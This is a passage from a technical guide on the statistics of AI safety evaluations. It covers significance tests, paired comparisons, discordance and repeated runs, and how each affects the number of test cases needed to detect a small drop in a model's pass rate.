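A common error in such calculations is to count the noise in only one of the two scores. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether agents that operate computers leak private information, gives a minimum detectable difference of 11.7 points for its main study, using a two-sided test of two proportions with 117 cases. That figure seems too low, because it corresponds to a Cohen's *h* of 0.259, or 2.80/√117, which is the right value for comparing one sample with a known rate. If both groups have 117 cases, *h* has to be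 √2 times as large, and the minimum detectable difference is about 16 points. This doesn't threaten the study's main findings, since the gap between its best and worst models was 84 points. The error matters more when a team wants to detect a difference near the limit of its suite, because the team would plan for half as many cases as it needs.

### Where the formula fails

The derivation treats each score as normally distributed. This approximation works well enough with 23 and 46 expected failures, but not when a version fails only one or two cases.

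Suppose version A's true pass rate is 99%, version B's is 98%, and each is tested on 50 cases. The formula gives a power of about 6% for detecting the difference. The most likely result for A is no failures. In that case, the usual *z*-test, which is based on the normal distribution, reaches significance only if B fails at least four cases, which happens less than 2% of the time. After allowing for the times when A also fails a case, the true power is about 1%. The false-alarm rate is 0.2%, rather than the nominal 5%.

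At other pass rates and suite sizes, the *z*-test makes the opposite error and gives more false alarms than it should. A traditional rule, Cochran's criterion, allows the test if every expected count is at least five. For two suites of equal size near the ceiling, this requires at least ten failures in total. Versions A and B would reach ten failures on average with about 333 cases each. With that many cases, the test is reasonably valid, but it would still miss a one-point fall more than four times in five.

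The traditional alternative for small samples is *Fisher's exact test*. It takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how likely they would be to split at least this unevenly between the versions if both were equally safe. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, and often far below it. With 50 cases per version, if A has no failures, the result is significant only if B has at least six. Two versions that both pass 99% of cases would produce a false alarm less than once in 50,000 comparisons, and the power to detect a fall to 98% is about 0.03%.

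The test is so conservative mainly because there are few possible outcomes, as *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* explains. For example, six failures in total can split between the two versions in only seven ways. If only the most uneven splits count as significant, the false-positive rate is well below the 5% limit, but including the next most uneven splits raises it well above 5%, so the test has to use the lower rate.

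*Exact unconditional tests* avoid most of this problem by considering every possible pair of failure counts, whatever the total. The calculation has three steps:

1. Assume that both versions have the same failure rate, and pick a value for it.
2. Add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme as the observed one.
3. Repeat for every other common failure rate, and take the largest sum as the p-value.

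Lydersen, Laake and Fagerland (2007), in *Bedre hypotesetester i 2x2 tabeller* ("Better hypothesis tests in 2×2 tables"), compare the two approaches on a trial of adrenaline for children with cardiac arrest. One of 34 children survived for 24 hours after a high dose, compared with seven of 34 after a standard dose. Fisher's test uses only the nine ways in which eight survivors could split between the groups, and gives a p-value of 0.054. The unconditional test uses all 1,225 possible outcomes and gives 0.028. Both tests are exact, but the difference is significant at the 5% level only under the unconditional test.

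The choice of test also affects the sample size needed. Lydersen and colleagues find that detecting a difference between 3% and 20% with 80% power requires 60 observations per group with Fisher's test and 52 with an unconditional test. The formula above also gives 52. For the fall from 99% to 98%, a standard correction that approximates Fisher's test raises the number of cases needed per version by about 200, to about 2,500.

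One version of these tests, *Boschloo's test*, uses the p-value from Fisher's test to rank outcomes by how extreme they are. It is always at least as powerful as Fisher's test, and SciPy, a free Python library, includes it. The *mid-p* version of Fisher's test counts only half of the probability of outcomes exactly as likely as the observed one. It is easy to calculate and gives a p-value of 0.030 for the cardiac arrest trial, but its false-alarm rate can slightly exceed the 5% limit.

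When pass rates are near 100%, the largest sum in step 3 of an unconditional test may come from a common failure rate that the data clearly rule out, such as 50%. Berger and Boos's refinement searches only the failure rates within a very wide confidence interval, and adds a tiny amount to the p-value to account for the chance that the true rate lies outside it. In an example in Lydersen's *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (2018), this lowers the p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499.

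*A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* also finds that Fisher's test is the least powerful of the five tests it compares and an approximate likelihood-ratio test the most powerful, based on all possible tables rather than a simulation. A test can look powerful simply because it flags differences too often, including when none exist, so this result isn't a reason to prefer approximate tests.

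An unconditional test is better than Fisher's test for a release decision, provided the team chooses it before looking at the data. Lydersen and colleagues conclude that researchers should practically never use Fisher's test. Some statisticians defend it, arguing that the total number of failures gives almost no information about which version is worse, so the analysis should treat that total as fixed. They also argue that the test seems conservative only to people who insist on a fixed 5% threshold, but a release team usually does have a fixed threshold, because it has to decide whether to block the release.

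Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison instead. In their simulations of two models tested on separate questions, the normal approximation again gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples, while intervals based on Fisher's test were too wide. Their method draws a few thousand plausible failure rates for each version, given its results and a uniform prior, and subtracts one set from the other. The interval is the middle 95% of these differences. The probability that version B is worse is the share of draws in which B has the higher failure rate.

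For example, suppose version A fails 10 of 1,000 cases and version B fails 20. The Bayesian method gives about a 96% probability that B is worse. The *z*-test gives a p-value of 0.066, which is not significant at the 5% level, and Fisher's test gives about 0.10. A team could easily read the 96% as confirming a regression and the 0.10 as showing that there is none, although both come from the same 30 failures. The team should choose the method in advance, along with the result that would block a release.

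Lydersen describes the Agresti-Caffo interval, which can be calculated without simulation. The method adds one pass and one failure to each version's results, then applies the normal approximation. If both versions pass all 50 of their cases, the interval for the difference in pass rates runs from −5.3 to 5.3 points, so either version could still be about five points better than the other.

### Checking power by simulation

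A team can check the formula by simulating its own evaluation many times. For two versions with separate cases, the procedure is short:

1. Choose the two pass rates, the number of cases per version and the exact test that the real analysis will use.
2. Draw a random number of failures for each version from a binomial distribution with its failure rate.
3. Run the test on those failures and record whether it finds a significant fall.
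4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Repeat the whole simulation with both pass rates set to 99%, to check the false-alarm rate.
6. Change the number of cases and start again until the power reaches its target.

In a two-sided test, step 5 should count significant changes in both directions.

Power calculated by simulation is an estimate with a margin of error. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to choose the number of listeners and automated judges, and 300 simulations gave a power of 87%, with a 95% interval from 83% to 91%. The paper defines power as the chance of recovering the correct ranking of the systems, but the margin of error works the same way. For a power of 80%, the margin is about 4.5 points with 300 simulations and 0.8 points with 10,000.

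If the two versions run on separate, independent cases, a team can calculate power without random draws. On 2,316 cases, neither version has a realistic chance of more than 100 failures, so there are only about 10,000 pairs of failure counts to consider. A computer can add up the probabilities of the pairs that reach significance, and the total is the power. Simulation is more useful when the design is too complicated for a formula, such as when the team runs each case several times or the cases come in related groups.

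Several free tools do these calculations. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, a Python library that simulates evaluations and estimates minimum detectable effects. Chandrahas's evalci offers both the two-proportion formula and a simulation that can account for cases that are hard for both versions. He warns that its setting for shared difficulty is a simplification and that the results are only indicative. Spower, an R package described on RDocumentation, estimates power by repeatedly running a user-written function that simulates one experiment and returns its p-value.

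### Power calculated after the test

When a test finds no significant difference, calculating post-hoc power, also called *observed power*, doesn't show whether the suite was large enough, because it adds no information beyond the p-value.

Suppose a team runs 1,000 cases per version and version A fails 10 of them. The table shows three possible results for version B.

| Failures of version B | p-value | Observed power |
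|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 17 | 0.17 | 27% |
| 30 | 0.001 | 89% |

All three rows use the same suite, and its power to detect a fall from 99% to 98% is about 45% whatever the results. Observed power differs between the rows because its formula treats the observed difference as the true one. A result exactly at the 5% threshold has an observed power of 50%, so a result that misses significance always has less. After a non-significant result, observed power therefore makes any suite look too small, even one with 100,000 cases used to compare two equally safe versions.

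Retrospective power is just as misleading after a significant result. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for its main comparison, where the observed difference was 12.8 points. *Capable but Careless* reports "retrospective power" above 0.997 for its four headline comparisons. These figures follow from the very small p-values and add no information, though they may reassure readers about the design of the studies. The sycophancy paper also gives power of 0.42 to 0.80 for individual models. If those figures were also calculated from the observed differences, the lowest is equivalent to a p-value of about 0.08.

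A power calculation done after the test is legitimate if the team doesn't take the size of the change from the results. The "observed power" row in Kaur's reporting template meets this condition because she defines it as the power to detect a change that the team specified in advance. The team can also report a confidence interval for the difference. If version A fails 10 of 1,000 cases and version B fails 17, the 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.3 points in the pass rate to a fall of 1.7 points. A team that would block a release over a one-point fall needs more cases, because this interval includes both no change and falls of more than one point.

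## How much does running both versions on the same cases save?

A team that runs both versions on the same cases needs between about 780 and 2,350 cases to detect a fall in the pass rate from 99% to 98%, compared with 4,632 if it runs each version on a separate sample. The number needed with shared cases depends on how often the two versions fail different cases.

### Only disagreements matter

Suppose a team runs both versions on the same 1,000 cases. Version A fails 10 and version B fails 20. The team can sort the cases into a two-by-two table, for example:

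| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 975 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 |

The 975 cases that both versions pass and the five that both fail add the same amount to each score, so they don't affect the difference. The one-point gap comes from the other 20 cases, which are called *discordant pairs*. Fifteen are new failures, which A passes and B fails, and five are fixed failures, which A fails and B passes. The *discordance* is the share of all cases that are these pairs, here 2%.

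The standard test for such data is *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the versions are equally safe, a discordant pair is as likely to be a new failure as a fixed one, like a coin toss. With *b* new failures and *c* fixed failures, the test statistic is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For 15 new and five fixed failures, *z* is 2.24 and the p-value is 0.025. An exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal distribution, and gives 0.041.

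The same two scores can come from very different tables:

| Failed by both | New failures | Fixed failures | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.099 |

The *z*-test for separate samples gives 0.066 in every row, because it uses only the totals. A paired test requires the result of each case under each version, so the team should save these results with every release.

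### Deriving the number of cases

Give each case a score of 1 if it is a new failure, −1 if it is a fixed failure, and 0 if the versions agree. The average score is the fall in the pass rate, *δ*. The squared score is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for every other case, so its average is the discordance, *d*. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or *d* − *δ*². Putting this into the same argument as for separate samples gives

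*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

R. J. Connor published a sample-size formula of this kind in 1987. Some calculators leave out *δ*² when setting the significance threshold, which adds about five cases in this example.

For the fall from 99% to 98%, *δ* is 0.01, and the number of cases depends on the discordance:

| How the versions' failures relate | Discordance | Cases | Expected new failures | Expected fixed failures |
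|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fails everything that A fails, and more | 1% | 778 | 8 | 0 |
| B fails half of what A fails | 2% | 1,562 | 23 | 8 |
| Failures are unrelated | 2.96% | 2,316 | 46 | 23 |

Discordance must be between 1% and 3%, because a one-point fall in the pass rate requires new failures on at least 1% of cases, and the two versions' failures add up to only 3% of cases. At 3%, A and B never fail the same case, and the team needs 2,347 cases.

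When the two versions' failures are unrelated, the paired formula gives 2,316 cases, the same as the number per version for separate samples. Both designs take 4,632 runs, but the paired design needs half as many distinct cases. That saves the team time, because writing and reviewing a safety case can take an expert far longer than running it. With 1% discordance, the paired design needs only a sixth of the distinct cases and a third of the runs that separate samples would need.

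In an example from Card and colleagues, McNemar's test on 500 items has only about 25% power to detect a two-point difference between models that agree on 90% of the items. Reaching nearly 80% power would take 2,000 items at the same rate of agreement, but 500 would be enough if the models agreed on 97.5% of items.

### The correlation between versions has a ceiling

Some power calculators ask for the correlation between the two versions' results, *ρ*, instead of the discordance. The variance of the difference is then

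*p*A (1 − *p*A) + *p*B (1 − *p*B) − 2*ρ* √( *p*A (1 − *p*A) *p*B (1 − *p*B) ).

A correlation of 1 would require both versions to fail exactly the same cases, which is impossible if B fails twice as often as A. The correlation is highest when B fails everything that A fails. It then equals

√( [ (1 − *p*A) *p*B ] / [ *p*A (1 − *p*B) ] ) = √(0.0098 / 0.0198) ≈ 0.70.

When both pass rates are close to 100%, this limit is roughly the square root of the smaller failure rate divided by the larger, so it drops to about 0.58 if the failure rate triples. For versions A and B, pairing can therefore reduce the number of cases per version by at most a factor of three.

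A team that borrows a correlation from a capability test can easily exceed the limit. Entering a correlation of 0.9 for versions A and B gives about 350 cases, on which the team would expect only three or four new failures. Entering the discordance instead avoids the problem, because a one-point fall obviously requires a discordance of at least 1%.

### Six discordant pairs at minimum

If all the discordant pairs are new failures, the exact two-sided p-value is twice the chance of a fair coin landing heads that many times in a row. Five new failures give 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, and six give 3.1%, so an exact test needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to find a significant change at the 5% level. If the new version also fixed one old failure, the test needs eight new failures.

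On a 50-case suite, six new failures lower the pass rate by 12 points. If the true pass rate falls from 99% to 98% and B fails every case that A fails, the chance of six or more new failures is about one in 90,000. If the two versions fail independently, the power is still only about 0.03%. For 80% power on 50 cases, the pass rate has to fall by about 15 points, even if B fixes none of A's failures.

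*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) applies the same calculation to a suite of 60 tasks. It gives the minimum detectable effect as ten points (six of the 60 tasks), which is the smallest observed change that can be significant. But according to Sethi's table, the power to detect a true ten-point change is only 56%. Reaching 80% power takes a change of about 13 points. For a one-point change, Sethi lists 800 tasks. An exact calculation gives 790, so the formula's 778 is close even with so few expected failures.

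The six-pair minimum also limits what a team can show about improvements. Sethi tested add-ons that let a model replace an answer when it seemed unsure. The model got four of 60 maths problems wrong, so an add-on that changed only wrong answers could fix four at most. Four fixes and no new failures give a p-value of 0.125, so no add-on of this kind could have produced a significant result. The same limit applies to a safety filter that only blocks harmful responses. If version A passes 99% of cases, the suite needs 600 cases for A to fail six on average, and testing a filter that fixes only some of those failures would take a larger suite.

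### Which version of the test to use

The six-pair minimum applies to the exact test, which is stricter than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs each. At a nominal level of 5%, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%. The ordinary *z* version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never rose above 5.4%.

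For any situation, the paper recommends a mid-p version, which works like the mid-p version of Fisher's test. The recommended version's false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. In one example, doctors checked 21 children for an airway problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the problem and one recovered. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, the *z* version 0.034 and the mid-p version 0.039.

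The mid-p version needs five discordant pairs in the same direction and the *z* version needs four, compared with six for the exact test. A 50-case suite still can't detect a small change, because even four new failures are a fall of eight points. On larger suites the differences between the versions are modest. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated tests with 500 pairs and pass rates of 50% to 90%, in conditions where the formula predicted 80% power. The *z* and mid-p versions had a median power of 79%, compared with 76% for the exact test.

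### Savings on real tests

Kotawala also measured how much pairing saves on real data, using results from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The data covered five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four capability tests, which gave ten pairs of models per test and 40 comparisons in all. For each comparison, Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to detect the observed gap with and without pairing.

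The median saving was a factor of 2.15. Half of the comparisons fell between 1.60 and 2.75, and the full range was 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala checked the paired formula on three of the comparisons by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size from the real results. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the 80% target.

If the median saving carried over to versions A and B, the team would need about 1,080 cases, but that is an optimistic assumption to plan on. Kotawala checked three gaps of between six and ten points, and many of the models scored between 60% and 85%, where paired results can be much more strongly correlated than near 100%. The largest savings in the study, above a factor of three, are impossible for A and B.

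Kotawala's second dataset shows the effect of discordance most clearly. It compares models ranked next to each other among the ten best on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test of 12,032 questions. The models ranked third and fourth, which seem from their names to be variants of the same model, were 0.10 points apart and disagreed on only 52 questions. The models ranked sixth and seventh were 0.08 points apart but disagreed on 2,888. Detecting the first gap would take about 34,000 questions, and detecting the second about 2.7 million, mostly because of the higher discordance and only slightly because the gap is smaller. Successive versions of one model may resemble the first pair more than the second, depending on how much the developer changed.

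Kotawala's main result is that many leaderboard rankings are "unresolved", meaning the test has fewer questions than the formula requires for the observed gap. In the first dataset, 11 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of two points or less, while all 23 with gaps above five points were resolved. In the second dataset, four of the nine were unresolved. The counts for MMLU-Pro were higher after allowing for related questions or continuous monitoring.

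But an "unresolved" gap can still be statistically significant. A ranking counts as resolved if the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The gap between the models ranked eighth and ninth on MMLU-Pro has a p-value of 0.007, so it is unresolved but significant at the usual 5% level. Like observed power, the label only restates the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges, but it is a useful warning that a test of the same size might not find the gap again.

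### Two errors about paired formulas

Miller's sample-size formula already assumes pairing, although Kotawala's paper describes it as unpaired and presents the median saving as an improvement on it. Miller writes "We assume a paired analysis", and his equation 9 subtracts twice the covariance between the two models' scores. With one run per case, this equation gives the same answer as Kotawala's formula. Miller's worked example requires 969 questions at an assumed correlation of 0.5, and would require 1,454 without pairing. The factor of 2.15 is still valid as a comparison with separate samples.

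Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut can give only about half the number of cases needed. The shortcut is to multiply the number of cases for an unpaired test by 1 − *ρ*. This works reasonably well if the unpaired number accounts for the noise in both scores, but not if it accounts for only one. In Kotawala's example, with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct answer is 1,028 cases, and the faulty shortcut gives 515.

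The error is real, but Kotawala seems to be wrong that G\*Power is one of its sources. Kotawala lists it among three calculators or formulas that lead to the error, on the grounds that it returns the one-score number. The sycophancy study in the previous section used G\*Power to compare 50% with 57% and got 796 observations per condition. That figure includes the noise in both conditions, and the one-score number would have been 398. A team can check any calculator in the same way, by entering two rates for which it already knows the required sample size.

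When pass rates are near 100%, even the correct shortcut underestimates the number of cases needed, because it assumes that both scores are equally noisy. For versions A and B at the maximum correlation of 0.70, it gives 687 cases when 778 are needed, and the faulty shortcut gives 334.

### A rule of thumb for paired noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models on many capability tests. For models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to *p* (1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate of one of the models. This equals the variance of a single model's score and is half the variance that two separate samples would give. A reader who knows only one model's standard error can therefore use it as a rough standard error for the difference.

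Wang explains the pattern with a simple statistical model. It assumes that each question has its own probability of being answered correctly, which is the same for both models, and that each model's answer is an independent draw. If these probabilities follow a particular U-shaped distribution, Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*), the variance of the difference is exactly *p*(1 − *p*). The distribution fitted the observed question-level scores well. At a pass rate of 99%, it implies that when one model fails a case, the other has about a 50% chance of failing it too.

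The rule is ambiguous when pass rates are close to 100%, because it assumes that the two versions have nearly the same pass rate. At 50% and 49%, it makes almost no difference which rate a team uses. If version A passes 99% of cases and version B passes 98%, using A's rate gives a variance of 0.0099 and a requirement of 778 cases. That is the theoretical minimum, and it assumes that B fails every case that A fails. Using B's rate gives 1,538 cases. The average of the two rates gives about 1,160, which is a more sensible guess.

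It is also unclear whether the rule applies to safety tests. Wang used only tests of correctness and says other kinds remain to be checked. Models may find the same maths problems hard because they learned from similar data, but developers often train a new version on the old version's known failures. Such training could fix most of those failures while introducing others, and the two versions would then share fewer failures than Wang's model predicts. A minor update might do the opposite and leave nearly all the old failures in place.

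### Estimating the discordance in advance

A small pilot sample estimates the discordance as poorly as it estimates the pass rate. If the versions disagree on four of 200 cases, the estimated discordance is 2%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.5% to 5%. That interval is wider than the 1% to 3% range already implied by the planned pass rates.

Card and colleagues suggest three other sources. One is the models' agreement on a validation set, if both have results on it. For 144 models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, agreement on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with agreement on the test questions. A safety team could use an older suite in the same way if its cases resemble the new ones and weren't used to train either version.

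Another option is to predict agreement from the two scores with a regression. Card and colleagues fitted such a regression to results from ten language models on a set of language tasks, and it explained 97% of the variation. But an error of a point or two is too large when the plausible range of discordance is only two points wide. For scores of 99% and 98%, the regression predicts a discordance of 2.0%. Rounding its coefficients to two decimals, as the paper does in its text, changes the prediction to 2.6% and adds almost 500 cases to the required sample. A similar regression for SQuAD 2.0 predicts that the versions would agree on 100.2% of cases.

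When there is no data on how often the two versions disagree, Card and colleagues use a default from clinical trials, the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible disagreement rates. For versions A and B, the midpoint between 1% and 3% is 2%, which requires 1,562 cases.

The team's own release history is usually the best source for estimating the discordance. The most useful figure is the share of the old version's failures that the new version also failed, which can be pooled over several past updates. If that share is *s*, the discordance for versions A and B is 3% − 2% × *s*. For example, if earlier versions failed 30 cases in total and their successors failed 24 of them, *s* is 80%, the discordance is 1.4%, and the team needs about 1,090 cases. The 95% interval for *s* is 61% to 92%, which corresponds to roughly 1,400 cases at the low end and 900 at the high end.

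This estimate assumes that the next update will resemble the previous ones. If the developer has changed the training method or trained the new version on the old version's failures, the team should plan for a discordance close to 3%.

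## How do repeated runs of each case change the number?

A team can use fewer cases by running each one several times, but only if failures are partly random from run to run. Repeats add no information if a version fails the same cases every time, while five runs of one case give as much information as single runs of five cases if every failure is pure chance, unrelated to the case.

### Splitting the variance

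Suppose each case has its own probability of failing under a given version, and a team draws *n* cases, runs each one *R* times and reports the average. The score then has two sources of noise.

The *variance between cases* measures how much the failure probabilities differ from one case to the next, and no number of repeats can reduce it. The *variance within a case* comes from the runs. For a case with failure probability *f*, it is *f* (1 − *f*), and averaging *R* independent runs divides it by *R*. The variance of the score is therefore

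( *V*between + *V*within / *R* ) / *n*,

where *V*within is the average over all cases. Miller derives the split from a standard result, the law of total variance. With one run per case, the two parts add up to *p* (1 − *p*), the variance that the earlier formulas used.

The *intraclass correlation* of the runs, or ICC, is the share of the total that lies between cases:

ICC = *V*between / ( *V*between + *V*within ).

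The variance of the score can then also be written as

[ *p* (1 − *p*) / (*nR*) ] × [ 1 + (*R* − 1) × ICC ].

The first factor is the variance that *nR* separate cases would give. The second, the *design effect*, is how much reusing the same cases multiplies that variance. As *R* grows, the variance falls towards *V*between / *n*, so repeats can reduce it by at most a factor of 1/ICC. With an ICC of 0.5, repeats can at most halve the number of cases needed, however many times each case is run.

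### Three ways to pass 99%

Three versions could all pass 99% of runs and still need very different suites:

- *Stubborn failures*: 1% of cases always fail and the rest never do.
- *Random failures*: every case fails on 1% of runs.
- *Fragile cases*: 5% of cases fail on 20% of runs and the rest never do.

For the fragile cases, the variance between cases is 0.05 × 0.2² − 0.01² = 0.0019 and the variance within them is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008, which gives an ICC of 0.19. The table shows how many cases, run five times each, match the precision of 1,000 cases run once.

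| Pattern | ICC | Most that repeats can save | Cases at five runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn failures | 1 | nothing | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Random failures | 0 | no limit | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fragile cases | 0.19 | a factor of 5.2 | 354 | 1,770 |

With fragile cases, running each case five times cuts the number of cases needed by about 65% but raises the total number of runs by about 77%. Repeats never reduce the total number of runs, and they leave it unchanged only if failures are completely random. They are worthwhile when adding a new case takes much more time or money than another run.

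A single run of the suite can't distinguish the three patterns, because all of them produce about ten failures in 1,000 cases. Five runs can. Each pattern gives about 50 failures in 5,000 runs, but spreads them differently:

| Failed runs out of five | Stubborn failures | Random failures | Fragile cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 cases | 951 cases | 966 cases |
| One | 0 | 48 | 20 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 10 |
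| Three or four | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Five | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the pass rate is near 100%, the ICC is almost the same as the chance that a case which failed one run will fail another. If *q* is that chance and *f* is the overall failure rate, the ICC is (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). A team can therefore get a rough estimate by rerunning only the cases that failed. For example, if 10 of 1,000 cases fail and rerunning each of them ten times produces 20 failures, the estimated ICC is about 0.19. Ten cases are a small sample, so it helps to pool reruns from several past releases. The reruns are only for planning, and the original failures still count in the score.

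### Comparing two versions with repeated runs

For two versions on the same cases, Miller's formula splits the variance of the difference in the same way. If version A runs *R*A times per case and version B runs *R*B times, the number of cases for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power is

*n* = 7.85 × ( *ω*² + *σ*A² / *R*A + *σ*B² / *R*B ) / *δ*².

Here *δ* is the change in the pass rate, and *σ*A² and *σ*B² are the two versions' within-case variances, averaged over cases. The term *ω*² is the variance across cases of the difference in failure probability between the two versions.

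Suppose version A has the fragile cases described above, and version B fails the same fragile cases on 40% of runs instead of 20%. The pass rate falls from 99% to 98%. The failure probabilities differ by 0.2 on 5% of cases and are equal on the others, so *ω*² is 0.0019. The within-case variances are 0.008 for A and 0.012 for B.

| Runs of each case, per version | Cases | Total runs, both versions | Fragile cases expected |
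|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,719 | 3,438 | 86 |
| 2 | 935 | 3,740 | 47 |
| 5 | 464 | 4,640 | 23 |
| 10 | 307 | 6,140 | 15 |
| No limit | 150 | – | 7 or 8 |

The two versions don't need equal numbers of runs. If the team has stored 20 runs per case from version A, five runs of version B on 369 cases are enough.

The smaller suites in this table may contain too few fragile cases to detect the regression. Only fragile cases provide evidence of it, and a suite of 464 contains about 23 of them on average, though by chance it could contain from about 14 to 33. If an exact test treats each case's average difference as one result, the six-pair minimum from the previous section applies to cases, however often the team runs each one. A suite of 150 would have about a 23% chance of containing fewer than six fragile cases, in which case no number of repeats would make the change significant.

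The calculation also assumes that the regression makes fragile cases worse. Suppose version B instead behaves like A on the fragile cases but always fails another 1% of cases, which A always passed. The pass rate again falls from 99% to 98%, but the team needs 2,033 cases with one run per version, 1,029 with five, and at least 778 no matter how many runs it adds. A team that had planned on 464 cases with five runs would have about 47% power. Unless past updates show how regressions usually occur, it is safer to plan on 1,029 cases with five runs than on 464.

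In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of runs per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures are slightly off because he uses 1/9 for *ω*², the value for a correlation of one third, when his assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two models' question-level scores gives 1/12. The corrected effects are about 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects his example from the previous section, which should need 727 questions instead of 969.

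### Why 1,000 cases run five times aren't 5,000 results

The easiest mistake with repeated runs is to treat all *nR* of them as independent cases, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of the square root of the design effect. With five runs per case, this factor is 1.33 for fragile cases and 2.24 for stubborn failures. A team that compares two equally safe versions on separate samples this way will get a false alarm about 14% of the time for fragile cases and 38% for stubborn failures, instead of the nominal 5%.

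Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error on programming problems that each model attempted five times. The pooled interval was typically half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. It was typically twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the fixed set of problems, because pooling mixes in the differences between problems.

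One of Anthropic's older results is hard to interpret for a related reason. The Claude 2 model card, which Kaur discusses, reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four of 328 is a valid rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the rate per response is unknown because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Dividing four by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could have produced between four and 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. The card also reports that one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which suggests that failures on the same prompt were correlated.

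The correct method is to average the runs of each case and treat the *n* averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √*n* is the standard error for the wider population of cases, and it includes noise from both the choice of cases and the variation between runs. To compare two versions, the team subtracts one version's average from the other's on each case and calculates the standard error of the mean difference in the same way. McNemar's test no longer applies directly, because a difference can now be a fraction such as 0.4.

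### How often verdicts change between runs

*The Instability of Safety*, which found that single runs of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, also covers three other open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds per temperature. A grader labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Across the 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Across the five runs at temperature 1.0, it changed for 13% to 24%.

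Part of this comes from the three-way scale. On average, 24.9% of prompts had a change, but this fell to 17.8% if partial help counted as unsafe and to 11.4% if it counted as safe. The changes also varied widely by topic. For Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts had fewer than 16 of 20 runs in agreement, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts did. A suite's ICC will therefore depend on which topics it covers.

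These flip rates don't show how many cases repeated runs would save, because a flip rate rises with the number of runs and so can't replace the ICC. Over 20 runs, a version with a 99% pass rate would flip on 18% of cases if its failures were random, but on 5% if they came from fragile cases. The four models in the study also refused only 79% to 93% of the time, well below the ceiling.

Scores also vary between runs for agents that take many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models with two kinds of agent software on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. They tested each combination ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores in each set of ten identical tests differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs of the same task usually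 diverged within the first 1% of their text, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different first command and then to a different outcome.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent at the median noise level they measured. That number is correct only for claims about these 500 tasks, because it counts only the noise between runs. Claims about new tasks also carry uncertainty from differences between tasks, which more runs can't reduce. Even with unlimited runs, 500 tasks can reveal a one-point change only if the difference between the two agents' success rates has a standard deviation of less than about eight points across tasks.

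### Why two studies disagree about repeats

Zhou and colleagues conclude that repeated runs of each case help little, while Wang finds that they can greatly increase power. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measure.

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming site that checks solutions automatically. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. The ICC had a median of 0.74 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the 14 models with consistent settings. On average, all five runs gave the same result in about 80% of cases. Compared with a single run, unlimited repeats could therefore reduce the variance of the median model's score by a factor of only 1.34, which would narrow its confidence interval by 14%. For the most variable model, the interval could narrow by 23%.

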